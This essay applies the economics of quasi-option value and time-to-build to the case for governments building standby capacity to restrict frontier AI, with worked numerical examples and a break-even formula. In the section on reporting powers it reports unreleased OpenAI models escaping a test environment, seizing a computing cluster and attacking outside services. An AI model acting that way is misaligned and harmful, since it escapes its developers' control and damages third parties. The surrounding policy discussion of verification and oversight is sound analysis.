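# Quasi-option value and the case for building standby capacity to restrict AI

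## Paying now for the ability to restrict AI later

Standby restriction capacity means the staff, legal powers and technical tools that would let a government restrict AI development soon after deciding to. A government can pay for this capacity years in advance, or it can wait until the need is plain and then build it in a hurry. Economists studied a similar choice in the 1970s when they asked whether to dam a canyon or clear a forest before knowing how much people would come to value it. They found that when a loss is permanent and more information is coming, keeping the choice open has a value of its own, now called quasi-option value.

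Similar reasoning reached mainstream AI policy on July 28, 2026, when employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies that build the most capable AI models published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,171 signatures at an early count, and the blogger Willison (2026) reported 1,324 on August 2. The signatories include Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They signed as individuals, not on behalf of their employers.

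The signatories argue that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, with AI systems inventing and testing the next AI systems. Nobody can predict how much this would speed up progress, but capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the results. Society may therefore need "the option to buy time". No company or country wants to slow down alone, because its rivals would carry on. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) likened this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does what is best for itself and all of them end up worse off. The means of slowing everyone together do not yet exist, so the signatories ask the US government to back international work on the technical and political "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Pacing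 here means limiting the speed of frontier AI development by law or by agreement.

The employees who signed the letter are not asking anyone to slow down today, though some of the coverage gave that impression. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN story that ABC7 Los Angeles ran on July 29, opened with top staffers urging the government to slow the pace of development. In line with the letter, Fortune's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported the same day that the employees wanted help building tools to slow AI development "if it ever becomes necessary".

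### Restricting, building and activating

The two news stories differ because they combine decisions that a government can make separately. It can restrict now, for example by capping the computing power used to train a model. It can build standby capacity while leaving developers free to carry on as before. And it can later use that capacity to impose limits, a step called *activation*. Building the capacity does not commit a government to activation, and it might never use the capacity if the risks turn out smaller than people feared.

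In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) credited much of the letter's success to its separation of preparing from acting, which let people sign who favor getting ready but do not think the evidence yet justifies acting. The comments beneath the letter support this. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement helps establish common knowledge about a "possible need for coordination mechanisms". Leo Gao of OpenAI went much further and wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". Outside the companies, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the launch of Team Human, a public movement that demands an international agreement to slow AI down. Its supporters would need most of the same mechanisms to get the restrictions they want.

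Governments can also restrict AI without having built much capacity to do so. In June 2026 the White House asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of its GPT-5.6 model, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), and a similar directive forced Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July, attributes the Anthropic decision to a contest for influence among presidential advisers. The government's technical experts seem to have tested the model only days before it went offline, and their findings apparently had little influence. The government later approved GPT-5.6 and allowed Mythos back on a limited basis.

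Governments can already impose blunt restrictions at home on companies within reach of their courts. So the case for standby capacity is that it would let them act selectively and together with other countries. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, made this point in an August 2026 report responding to the letter. IFP warned that without better ways of checking compliance, pacing "could become a euphemism for pausing", because governments that cannot tell dangerous work from harmless work can only stop both.

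### What the capacity consists of

*Expert staff* are the people who can judge what a model can do and how dangerous that is. In the United States the nearest example is the team of testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that the administration has since renamed CAISSI. Transformer rates its technical talent among the strongest in Washington. But an Associated Press story of November 8, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), put its funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. The center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. In June a House committee advanced a bill to give it a basis in law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

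*Reporting powers* require developers to disclose what officials would otherwise not learn. One example would be a duty to report accidents involving models that a company uses only internally. In July, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, the main state laws on frontier AI at the time, make companies publish safety frameworks that cover internal models. According to IFP, neither would have required OpenAI to disclose the incident. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill from the same month, would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

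*Inspection* lets outsiders check for themselves, for example by giving an official the right to enter a data center, count its chips and see what they are running. Existing federal arrangements in the United States are voluntary. CAISI tests models by agreement with the companies, and six developers signed a set of safety commitments at the White House on September 29. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that the six have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, with no deadline for finishing the audits. Auditors hired by the companies can still find real faults, but they don't answer to the government as an official inspector would.

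*Verification* means checking that a developer or country keeps to a limit without having to trust its word. Suppose that two countries agree to run their existing models in certain data centers but to train no new ones there. Each could rerun a small random sample of the other's claimed work on trusted machines and check whether the results match. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, the hardware firm amodo describes a pilot of this kind that it is building on a rack of Nvidia chips. A startup called Lucid Computing runs a testbed in which a government-funded team tries to defeat such tools and publishes the results, including the failures. Both projects are small. IFP judges none of the technologies mature and estimates that barely 50 people worldwide work on them, by an optimistic measure. The shortage matters most for limits between countries, because IFP thinks the threat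 of legal action may be enough to enforce a limit within one country today.

*Legal authority* is the power to order a developer to stop and to penalize one that refuses. The June action against Anthropic, the best recent example, rested on export controls, which are meant to govern what leaves the country, and not on a power created for restricting AI. The White House's executive order on frontier models, also from June, moves away from creating such a power. NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* quotes a post in which David Sacks, formerly the president's adviser on AI, stressed that the order "expressly forbids" any new licensing or permitting regime.

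### Four quantities

Whether it makes sense to pay for all this before anyone knows that it will be necessary depends on four things.

The value of standby capacity depends on how much of the potential loss from AI is irreversible, meaning that nobody can undo it or that undoing it would cost too much. A company can withdraw a chatbot that gives bad advice, but it cannot withdraw a model after publishing its weights, the numbers that make the model work, because strangers hold copies. A pandemic engineered with a model's help would also be irreversible and much graver, as would the loss of human control over very capable systems. Many other harms from AI are expensive but recoverable. If those make up most of the danger, a government can wait for the damage to appear and then respond, so readiness is worth less. Restriction also causes irreversible harm, such as the deaths of patients while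 a cure is delayed.

*How much people will learn, and when.* An option to act later is useful only if better information arrives before the loss occurs. One open question is whether automated research speeds up AI progress. In August, IFP found conflicting signs. Anthropic's own tests put its Mythos models on a new, higher trend line, while the independent research group Epoch AI saw no recent speedup. Tests of later models could show which reading is right, but only if somebody builds those models. This would be *learning by doing*, which comes only from building or deploying more of the technology. *Learning by waiting* comes with time, for instance from further study of existing models. A restriction today would cut off learning by doing, whereas building standby capacity allows both kinds of learning to continue until the restriction is activated.

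*How long building takes.* Suppose that the inspectors and tools take two years to assemble and that the world gets six months' warning of a serious danger. A government that starts work on the day of the warning will be eighteen months late. If those times were reversed, it would lose nothing by waiting. People close to the subject tend to expect building to take longer than the warning allows. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei called on the world to activate "a slow and rickety policy apparatus" to meet risks that would compound quickly. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, had complained in May that Washington lacked any reliable process for working through disagreements about frontier AI. On the other hand, a real scare would bring in a lot of money and talent, so a *crash build*, one that starts only after the danger has become clear, might go faster than the same work does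 at today's pace. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expects something like this for CAISI: nothing may happen for a while, then "some scary thing happens" and there is sudden interest in strengthening it. But the rush might produce poor results. IFP worries that frightened politicians would turn to crude measures, such as a ban on new data centers.

Salaries, test equipment and research grants are easier to estimate than the *misuse cost*, the loss to expect if officials use the capacity when they should not, or for other ends. They might activate it on a false alarm, or turn it against a company they dislike. Recent events give some grounds for concern. In April the White House removed CAISI's new head, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. Transformer says some attributed the removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Critics told the Associated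 Press that the center's informal reporting line to the White House could politicize its findings. IFP rules out any measure that sets up a regulatory apparatus "likely to be misused", for example by concentrating power in a few companies.

### Uncertainty as a reason to hold off

Many people conclude from the same uncertainty that governments should leave AI alone for now. Sacks made the political case after the June restrictions, writing that the president had declared a year earlier that the way to win the AI race was to be pro-innovation, and that "we deviate from that strategy at our peril". Part of this case is the fear of handing China the lead, but there is also a more general argument that does not depend on rivalry. Officials who write rules before the facts are in will probably aim at the wrong target. Restriction slows growth and delays medicines immediately, while its benefits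 are conjecture. Regulation is also hard to reverse, because agencies acquire budgets and defenders, firms that have paid to comply may come to like rules that keep smaller rivals out, and legislatures rarely go back to fix old rules. Someone who values keeping options open should therefore be wary of losing the option of a lightly regulated industry.

This is a good argument against restricting now, and IFP accepts a fair amount of it. IFP says that nobody should take a decision to slow AI lightly, and that automation does not currently justify activating the measures it wants to plan. The argument has less force against building capacity, because a team of testers or a prototype verification tool does not delay anyone's training run. But it still has some force, because restrictions become easy to activate once the machinery exists. That ease is the whole purpose of building it if the danger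 is real, but a serious drawback otherwise. IFP responds by favoring measures that would be worth having even if automated research and its risks never arrive, such as better government expertise, which helps with many kinds of AI risk. This approach works well for staff and reasonably well for reporting, but badly for a standing power to halt training runs, which has hardly any other use.

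## The original argument: Arrow, Fisher and Henry on irreversible choices

The case for paying in advance for a power to halt training runs therefore rests on its value as an option. Economists first worked out how to calculate this kind of value for land. Fisher, Krutilla and Cicchetti (1972), in *The Economics of Environmental Preservation*, considered projects that would destroy a natural area for good, such as clear-cutting redwoods or building a hydroelectric plant in the Grand Canyon. The usual tool for judging such projects was cost-benefit analysis, which subtracts a project's expected costs from its expected benefits. "Expected" here means averaged over the possible outcomes, weighted by probability.

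Environmental losses were hard to fit into this scheme because nobody knew what a lost forest would have been worth to later generations. The economist Allen Kneese criticized studies of pollution damage for treating "a stochastic or probabilistic phenomenon as being deterministic", that is, for using one number where there should have been a range. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, one of the economists behind the 1972 work, quoted this complaint in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and asked what follows from taking the uncertainty into account. They showed that in certain important cases uncertainty about environmental costs lowers the net benefit of a project, and that an efficient policy will then generally restrict the activity to some degree.

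The French economist Claude Henry reached a closely related result in the same year. Linnemer (2026), in *Man of Merit*, writes that Henry was unusual in the 1970s for both publishing theory in leading journals and making detailed case studies of environmental decisions. One was about a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, proved that a planner who replaces uncertain quantities with their averages will choose the irreversible course more often than is optimal. He called this the irreversibility effect.

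### A tract of wild land and two periods

Fisher later restated both results in a single model with the economist Michael Hanemann. In *Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann 1989), a planner must decide how much of a tract of wild land to develop in each of two periods. Development is irreversible, so land developed in the first period stays developed in the second. The planner knows what developing or preserving the land will yield in the first period but not in the second. Benefits rise or fall in proportion to the area developed, which simplifies the mathematics because the best choice in the first period is always to develop everything or nothing.

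The model then compares two situations, and the whole argument depends on the difference between them. In one, the planner learns nothing new before the second period and so might as well make both decisions at the start. In the other, the planner learns the true value of the land before the second decision and can use that knowledge.

Fisher and Hanemann also make an assumption they call very important, that what the planner learns does not depend on how much land the planner has already developed. They have in mind something like a wild plant with unknown medical uses. Research on the plant will reveal those uses, and clearing its habitat will not. This is the learning by waiting described earlier. If the planner could learn the land's value only by building on part of it, leaving it alone would provide no information, and the argument for holding off would weaken or fail.

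### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Developing the tract yields 10 in each period. Preserving it yields 6 in the first period, perhaps from visitors. In the second period, preserving it yields 24 if the land turns out to hold something precious, which has probability 0.4, and nothing otherwise. All figures are in the same units, and there is no discounting.

| Plan | Now | Later, on average | Total |
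|---|---|---|---|
| Develop now | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Preserve in both periods | 6 | 9.6 | 15.6 |
| Preserve now, choose later without news | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| Preserve now, choose later with news | 6 | 15.6 | 21.6 |

A planner who works with averages multiplies 24 by 0.4 and values later preservation at 9.6. Development is worth 10, so this planner would develop in the second period even after preserving in the first. Preserving now therefore appears to earn 6 instead of 10 in the first period, with no later benefit. The two-period total is 16, compared with 20 from developing in both, so the planner develops at once.

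The better choice changes if the planner expects to learn the land's value before the second decision. If the land proves precious, the planner keeps it and gets 24. If it proves worthless, the planner develops it and gets 10. The expected second-period payoff is 0.4 × 24 + 0.6 × 10, or 15.6. Adding the 6 from the first period gives 21.6, which makes preserving now the better plan.

The quasi-option value is how much a planner who has preserved the land expects to gain from the news, which is 15.6 minus 10, or 5.6. The same figure comes from counting only news that changes the planner's decision, since other news adds nothing. If the tract turns out to be worthless, the planner develops it, as would have happened without the news. If it turns out to be precious, the planner keeps it preserved and gets 24 instead of 10. That gain of 14 has a probability of 0.4, so its expected value is 5.6.

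### Why the error runs in one direction

The general formula, which Hanemann developed in the 1980s, has the same structure. Write P for the second-period value of preserving the land and D for the second-period value of developing it, either of which may be uncertain. Then

quasi-option value = E[max(P, D)] − max(E[P], E[D])

where E stands for the average over possible outcomes and max for the larger of two numbers. In the first term the planner learns the outcome, picks the better use, and only then do the results go into an average. In the second term the averaging comes first and the planner picks afterwards. The first term can never be smaller than the second, since a planner who has the news is free to ignore it and do what the averages recommend. It is larger whenever some possible piece of news would change the choice. Mathematicians know this as a case of Jensen's inequality, a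 rule about averages of curved functions.

Relying on averages always biases the planner toward development because developed land stays developed. Its later value averages 10 in the example whether or not any news arrives, so a planner who overlooks the coming news values immediate development correctly but undervalues preservation. This bias would disappear if land left undeveloped now could not be preserved later, or if development could be undone at no cost.

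Fisher and Hanemann prove that full development in the first period is less likely to be the best choice when new information is coming than when it is not. They do not show that preservation is the best choice, and a sufficiently profitable project should still go ahead at once. The proof also depends on the choice being all or nothing. In *Information and the concept of option value* (1989), Hanemann warned that some of the conclusions need modifying when a planner can develop any fraction of the land, and climate economists later found cases in which the prospect of learning reverses the advice.

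There is some evidence that people reason this way when they face the choice themselves. In *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, Rauchs and Willinger (1996) varied how much information their subjects could expect before making later choices. The results strongly supported Henry's prediction that someone who expects to know more later will take a less irreversible position today. The subjects were individuals in a laboratory, though, and the result may not hold for a legislature under pressure from a developer.

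### Risk aversion has nothing to do with it

The planner in the example cares only about the average return and prefers waiting because its average is higher, at 21.6 against 20. The argument therefore doesn't depend on risk aversion, though many people read it as a plea for caution. A risk-averse person will accept a lower average return in exchange for more certainty, and so might preserve a forest to avoid a bad surprise.

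Waiting is riskier than developing now. Developing gives exactly 20, while waiting gives 30 if the land proves precious and 16 if it does not, and 16 is the more likely result. A planner who disliked risk enough would take the certain 20. Waiting has an advantage because the planner can respond to the facts, and this benefits someone indifferent to risk as much as anyone. Fisher and Hanemann note that benefits in their model can stand for utility, a measure of satisfaction that already reflects attitudes to risk. The model can therefore include risk aversion, but the proof does not use it.

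Arrow and Fisher called their value "quasi-option value" to distinguish it from an earlier idea, "option value". As Graham-Tomasi (1993) recounts in *Quasi-Option Value*, Burton Weisbrod introduced the earlier term in 1964 for the extra value, beyond the expected value of using a good, that people place on keeping it available. A person might pay a little to keep a park open without being sure of ever visiting it. Economists traced that premium to risk aversion and eventually agreed that it could be negative as well as positive. Arrow and Fisher's value is never negative and does not depend on attitudes to risk.

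### The value of information

Quasi-option value is similar to what decision theorists call the value of information, the most a person should pay to learn something before deciding. Fisher and Hanemann show that the two can differ. Quasi-option value is what the information is worth to someone who has already decided not to develop in the first period, whereas the value of information allows for the possibility that developing would have been better.

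In the example, a planner who will get no news does best by developing at once, which yields 20, and a planner who will get news does best by waiting, which yields 21.6. The news is therefore worth 1.6, much less than the quasi-option value of 5.6. If developing paid 15 in the first period instead of 10, immediate development would yield 25 in total, more than any other plan in the table. The news would then be worth nothing, because the planner would have developed the land before it arrived. But the quasi-option value would still be 5.6, since a planner who had preserved the land would still gain that much from learning what it held. The quasi-option value is always at least as large as the value of information, and it is not by itself a sufficient reason to wait.

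### The real-options version

Economists who study business investment approached the subject through financial options. A firm considering whether to build a factory resembles the holder of a call option, a contract that gives its owner the right, but not the duty, to buy a share at a fixed price. Robert Pindyck's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) starts from the premise that a firm usually cannot get its money back after investing but can usually delay, which gives it time to learn about prices and costs. Avinash Dixit and Pindyck developed the approach in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*, which made the idea of a real option widely known. Once the firm builds, it loses the chance to wait, and they argue that the firm should count the value of that lost chance among the costs of building.

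Dixit and Pindyck's option value measures something different from Arrow and Fisher's. It is the difference between the best an investor can do when free to invest now or later, with news arriving in between, and the best the same investor can do when the offer is now or never. The land planner who is free to wait gets 21.6. If the offer were now or never, the planner would develop, since that is worth 20 and preserving the land permanently is worth 15.6. The Dixit–Pindyck value is therefore 21.6 minus 20, or 1.6.

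Fisher argued in 2000 that the two option values were equivalent. Mensink and Requate (2005), in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, found flaws in his proof and split the Dixit–Pindyck value into two parts. The quasi-option value captures the benefit of new information. The pure postponement value is what the investor gains or loses by delaying when no information comes. In the example, delay without news yields 16 and developing at once yields 20, so the pure postponement value is minus 4. The news is worth 5.6 to a planner who waits, so the Dixit–Pindyck value, the net gain from being able to wait, is 1.6.

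*Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann option values equivalent?*, a reply by Aslaksen and Synnestvedt, sets out when the two values coincide. Its main point is that the environmental version, quasi-option value, assumes from the start that nobody invests in the first period, while the business version, the Dixit–Pindyck value, does not. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, gives an example in which a project costs 1 and pays back either 4 or nothing, with equal chances. Investing today has an expected profit of 1. An investor who waits to learn the outcome can avoid the bad case and earns 3 half the time, or 1.5 on average, but receives it later. If a unit received later is worth more than two-thirds of a unit today, waiting is better. If it is worth less, the investor should go ahead now. The Dixit–Pindyck value is then zero, but the quasi-option value is still positive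 because the news would have some value to someone who waited.

Both concepts lead to the same decision if the planner uses them properly, and Traeger gives a rule for each. With the Dixit–Pindyck value, the planner postpones whenever the value is positive. With the quasi-option value, the planner postpones if that value plus what Traeger calls the simple option value exceeds the ordinary net present value. The net present value is the gain from developing now over never developing, which in the land example is 20 minus 15.6, or 4.4. The simple option value is the value of being able to develop later if no news comes, which is 16 minus 15.6, or 0.4. Adding the quasi-option value of 5.6 gives 6, so the planner should wait. The margin is 1.6, the same as the Dixit–Pindyck value.

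Definitions of quasi-option value differ. The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment*, a handbook for government analysts, defines it as the expected value of waiting minus the better of developing now and preserving permanently. In the land example that would be 1.6, which is the Dixit–Pindyck figure, although the term is Arrow and Fisher's. Someone who reads that an option is worth 5.6 needs to know whether the cost of delay has already been subtracted. Below, quasi-option value has its original meaning, before that cost is subtracted.

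### How large it can be

Fisher and Hanemann applied the idea to a partly real case. In the 1970s, botanists in the Sierra de Manantlán in Jalisco, Mexico, found a perennial wild relative of corn that resisted several major virus diseases. Breeders might one day use it to produce corn that farmers don't have to replant every year. Fisher and Hanemann imagined a planner deciding, before the discovery, whether to preserve or develop the land. They assumed a one-in-four chance that preservation would bring any such benefit, worth at most $6.82 billion. They gave development a 90 percent chance of paying off, with a maximum benefit of $7 billion.

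On these assumptions, the expected future benefit was $3.111 billion from developing and only $0.763 billion from preserving. A planner who compared only these averages would develop for any first-period advantage, however small. The option value, though, was $0.328 billion, so the first-period advantage would have to exceed that amount to justify developing. The probabilities are assumptions chosen to illustrate the method, but the calculation shows that an option can be worth keeping even if its expected benefit is low, provided that the benefit would be very large if it came.

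Estimates from real decisions are scarce and point in different directions. The OECD handbook reviews a 2002 study of tropical forest in Costa Rica by Erwin Bulte and colleagues, which found that uncertainty about the forest's value justified keeping more of it. But this effect was much smaller than that of more ordinary questions, such as how to count the forest's benefits to the rest of the world. In a survey about water quality at Clear Lake, Iowa, people wanted a large discount for committing to improvements at once instead of taking another year to learn about them. On average, the discount was more than 75 percent of the total they would pay. Only 158 people took part, and their answers show how much they disliked committing early, which is not quite the same as how much they would have gained by waiting.

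The OECD handbook also warns against adding quasi-option value to the list of benefits as a separate item. Quoting the environmental economist Myrick Freeman and his coauthors, it explains that the value is a gain from better decisions, which appears only when an analyst compares a plan that uses later information with one that does not. A comparison of the four plans in the table that accounts for the news already includes the 5.6, so adding it to the 21.6 would count it twice.

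### What the result needs

The planner's reason to wait depends first on irreversibility, which in practice comes in degrees. A cleared forest may grow back, though with different species. Suppose the planner in the example could pay to restore developed land in the second period and recover the 24 if the land proved precious. If restoration cost less than 10, the best plan would be to develop now and restore if necessary. Between 10 and 14, restoring would still be worthwhile if the land proved precious, but the planner would have done better to wait. Above 14, nobody would pay to restore the land, so the development would be effectively irreversible.

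There must also be information still to come before the later decision. In the example, waiting is worth 21.6 if news is certain to arrive and 16 if none will. If the research might be inconclusive, waiting is worth 16 plus 5.6 times the probability that the research delivers an answer. Waiting therefore beats developing only if that probability is above five in seven, or about 71 percent. A planner who only hopes to know more later has a much weaker case for waiting than one who has commissioned a survey.

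Finally, the planner has to be *free to act on the news*. Suppose the survey finds the land precious, but the developer has meanwhile obtained an irrevocable permit. The planner gets 10 in the second period, as if the survey had never taken place. The same threshold of five in seven therefore applies to the chance of being able to act. If learning the truth is also uncertain, the two chances multiply. A planner with an 80 percent chance of learning the truth and an independent 80 percent chance of being able to act on it has only a 64 percent chance of both, which is too low to justify waiting in this example.

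Arrow, Fisher and Henry could largely assume that waiting would leave the choice open, because a forest stays standing until somebody decides to cut it down. AI companies keep developing their models unless somebody stops them, so a government that waits for better evidence can still restrict AI later only if its standby capacity is ready when the evidence comes.

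## Adding build time: when standby capacity is worth its cost

Building standby capacity takes money, and a government cannot recover most of it if it changes its mind. This complicates applying the result of Arrow, Fisher and Henry from forests to AI. They showed that a planner who expects new information has a reason to delay an irreversible step. A forest involves only one such step, but AI involves several, and a government that postpones one may have to take another.

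### Which step is irreversible?

Scaling AI, by training larger models and using them more widely, is the obvious candidate for a choice that is hard to reverse. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) describes how AI could become locked into infrastructure, financial obligations, company routines and labor arrangements, and argues for steering it before that happens. Once hospitals have reorganized around a model and lenders have financed the data centers, a government that wants to pull back has to disappoint everyone who has adjusted.

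Governments may also lose the ability to restrict AI because too many people have it. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) presents a model of AI progress in which large organizations have a big lead at first, but powerful systems eventually become about as common as computers. The paper calls the period of the lead a "governance window", during which a government has only a few developers to deal with. Afterwards there may be no particular group to restrict. The paper also raises the possibility that faster investment by a safe organization would help by giving it more time to do safety research before everyone else caught up. So readers who worry about the window closing could still disagree about whether to slow down.

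Some steps in scaling are also much easier to reverse than others. *Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) models a company that chooses between a cheap, easily reversed patch and a costly, irreversible change of architecture. The company's best strategy is to wait, patch, wait again and only rarely change the architecture, much as the large AI companies seem to do. Buhai is concerned with what the company can reverse at reasonable cost, but some steps that cost the company little are irreversible for the public, such as publishing a model's weights.

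A rigid law can also be hard to undo, for the reasons that opponents of early regulation give. Gibson and Tang, of the Harvard Kennedy School, suggest treating AI regulation as an investment that comes with options to delay, expand, revise or abandon it. Even if the law's text allows these changes, the options are useful only if officials monitor how the rules perform and are willing to reopen them.

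The third candidate is the money a government spends on enforcement. The government can reassign an analyst, but it can't sell a half-finished inspection protocol to recover what it spent.

Environmental economists have run into the same difficulty. *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Timing* explains that permanent pollution damage is a reason to act sooner, while the sunk cost of an environmental policy is a reason to wait and accept more pollution. Sims observes in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty* that the economic irreversibility, which includes political inflexibility as well as sunk costs, often has the larger effect.

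That observation counts against restricting AI early more than against building standby capacity, which should cost far less. But it does mean that a government cannot decide what to postpone from the theorem alone, because the answer depends on how large each loss is and how long it takes to get ready.

### Investment that takes years to complete

The best-known economic study of build time in business investment is Majd and Pindyck's *Time to Build, Option Value, and Investment Decisions* (1985, published in a journal in 1987). It considers a firm that can build a factory for $6 million but can spend no more than $1 million a year, so construction takes at least six years. The factory earns nothing until it is complete. The value of a finished factory fluctuates unpredictably, with a standard deviation of 20 percent a year in the base case. The firm can stop work at any time and resume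 later at no cost. Each dollar it spends buys the right to spend the next one, so the whole program is a *compound option*, an option on further options.

The spending has a present value of $5.65 million if the firm builds as fast as it can. Majd and Pindyck find that the firm should not start until a finished factory would be worth $11.02 million, about twice as much. Excluding the earnings that the firm gives up during six years of construction, the threshold is $7.69 million, still more than a third above the cost. If the firm could build the factory overnight, the threshold would be $8.6 million, so build time adds about $2.4 million. Greater uncertainty raises the threshold much further, to $24.53 million with a standard deviation of 40 percent.

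In the model, a slow build is a reason to wait even longer, but that conclusion may not apply to standby capacity. The firm in the model loses rather little by being late, because it gives up some years of earnings but still gets a working factory. Inspectors who arrive after a dangerous AI model's weights have spread may have nothing useful left to do.

The firm also learns nothing from building. Majd and Pindyck contrast this with a 1981 model by Kevin Roberts and Martin Weitzman, in which each stage of a project reveals something about what the finished project will be worth. In that model, a firm may have good reason to begin a project that looks like a loss overall, because it can stop after an early stage if the results are poor. Pindyck's *Investments of Uncertain Cost* (1992) studies a related uncertainty, about how much time, effort and material a project will take, which only doing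 the work can resolve. Verification tools seem to fit this description well, because nobody knows whether a system that rival countries would trust takes one year or six to build. A small pilot would help a government estimate the build time, which is one of the most important numbers in the calculation.

Sunk spending also changes later decisions. In Majd and Pindyck's example, a firm starts building a factory only if it is worth at least $11.02 million, but with only $1 million left to spend, the firm continues if the factory is worth as little as $1.82 million. This is sensible because the firm cannot get the earlier money back. Likewise, a government that has built most of its capacity will finish on much weaker evidence than it needed to begin, which may be one reason opponents resist even modest first steps.

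### When a long delay is a reason to start sooner

In 1996 Avner Bar-Ilan and William Strange showed that long delays can make uncertainty a reason to invest. Bloom (2013), in *Fluctuations in Uncertainty*, explains their result with the example of a drug company. The company can cancel a drug that proves unsafe and lose only what it has spent on research, but its gain from a successful drug has no such limit. Greater uncertainty about demand raises the possible gains while cancellation still limits the losses, so the company has more reason to go ahead.

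This effect is always present to some degree, but a firm that can build quickly doesn't need to start early to benefit from it, because it can wait for good news and then build. CFO's *holding tomorrow* (2013) gives housebuilders as an example of firms that build too slowly to do this. If prices shoot up, only those who started years ago have houses to sell. Waiting still protects slow builders against bad news, but they lose much of the benefit of good news.

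Later work has shown that this reversal happens only under particular conditions. Maoz (2008), in *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, reworked the 1996 model to give it an exact solution. Uncertainty always discourages investment when the delay is short, but when the delay is long enough, uncertainty encourages investment up to a point and discourages it beyond that, and a longer delay raises that point. Bar-Ilan (2000), in *Investment with an arithmetic process and lags*, found in a simple model that the length of the delay does not affect the best plan if the firm cannot abandon the project. Sarkar and Zhang (2013), in *Implementation lag and the investment decision*, found that longer delays and more uncertainty usually raise the threshold for investing, but that this can change if enough of the project is reversible or the project's value is growing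 fast.

These results imply that the argument for building standby capacity early depends a good deal on whether a government can actually shut it down. The argument is weaker for a permanent agency than for a testing team whose members can move to other work, because only the team closely resembles the drug company's research program.

An electric utility may be a closer comparison than a drug company, because it has to be ready for demand it does not control. Bar-Ilan, Sulem and Zanello (2000), in *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice*, model a utility that pays a penalty for each unit of demand it cannot meet and a cost, which may be smaller or larger, for each unit of idle capacity. When a new plant takes one year to build, uncertainty about demand leads the utility to postpone building, as the standard theory predicts. When it takes eight years, uncertainty matters much less, and for plausible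 values it makes the utility build slightly sooner and on a smaller scale. They also prove that if the delay is long enough and the utility does not discount the future, its best plan is the same as it would be without uncertainty.

So the utility model mostly removes a reason to wait and gives only a slight reason to hurry. It also implies that the utility should count plants under construction as if they were already running, because nothing it orders today could open before them. A government deciding how much more capacity to order should treat capacity already being built the same way.

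Most firms seem to invest less when they are uncertain. CFO describes a 2007 study by Nick Bloom, Stephen Bond and John Van Reenen of 672 British manufacturers, which found that firms cut investment as uncertainty rose and also responded less to new opportunities. Luke Stein and Elizabeth Stone examined 3,965 American firms between 1996 and 2011 and found that investment fell by about one percentage point for every ten-point rise in their measure of uncertainty. But Bloom notes that research and development spending seemed to increase. The theory of long delays would predict this, because research is slow, easy to stop, and occasionally pays off enormously.

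The research parts of standby capacity, such as new verification tools, share these features. A power to halt training runs does not, because officials could use it wrongly, which would be much worse than losing what the government spent on it. A calculation for standby capacity has to include that possibility, which the business models leave out.

### The break-even probability

Suppose that a government has to choose between building the capacity now and waiting. If it waits and the danger turns out to be real, it carries out a crash build. Let p be the probability that AI proves dangerous enough to justify restriction. The other quantities are:

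- K, the cost of building the capacity now, and M, the cost of keeping it up until the facts are in;
- q, the chance that officials misuse the capacity if there is no danger, and W, the loss if they do;
- B, the loss that a timely restriction averts;
- R, what the restriction itself costs in lost growth, delayed medicines and so on;
- K′, the cost of a crash build, and s, the share of B that the government fails to avert because the crash build takes time.

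Each plan has one result if the danger is real and another if it is not.

| Plan | Danger is real | No danger |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | B − R − K − M | −K − M − qW |
| Wait, then crash build if needed | (1 − s)B − R − K′ | 0 |

If the danger is real, building now is better by sB + K′ − K − M. The government avoids both the cost of a crash build and the damage that would have happened during it, but pays for construction and upkeep. The cost of the restriction cancels out because the government restricts under both plans. If there is no danger, building now is worse by K + M + qW.

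The break-even probability p* is the value of p at which the expected gain equals the expected loss:

p*(sB + K′ − K − M) = (1 − p*)(K + M + qW)

Collecting the terms in p* gives

p* = (K + M + qW) / (sB + K′ + qW)

Building now is the better plan whenever the government thinks the danger is more likely than this.

The formula depends on some strong assumptions. The first is that the government knows whether the danger is real by the time it must decide whether to restrict, and acts on that knowledge. The second is that a crash build is still worthwhile when the danger is real, so (1 − s)B is larger than K′ + R. The third is that having the capacity does not change p, though developers might become more careless if they believed someone else could step in. Finally, misuse includes only the additional misuse that the capacity makes possible, since governments can already do some damage with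 their blunt powers.

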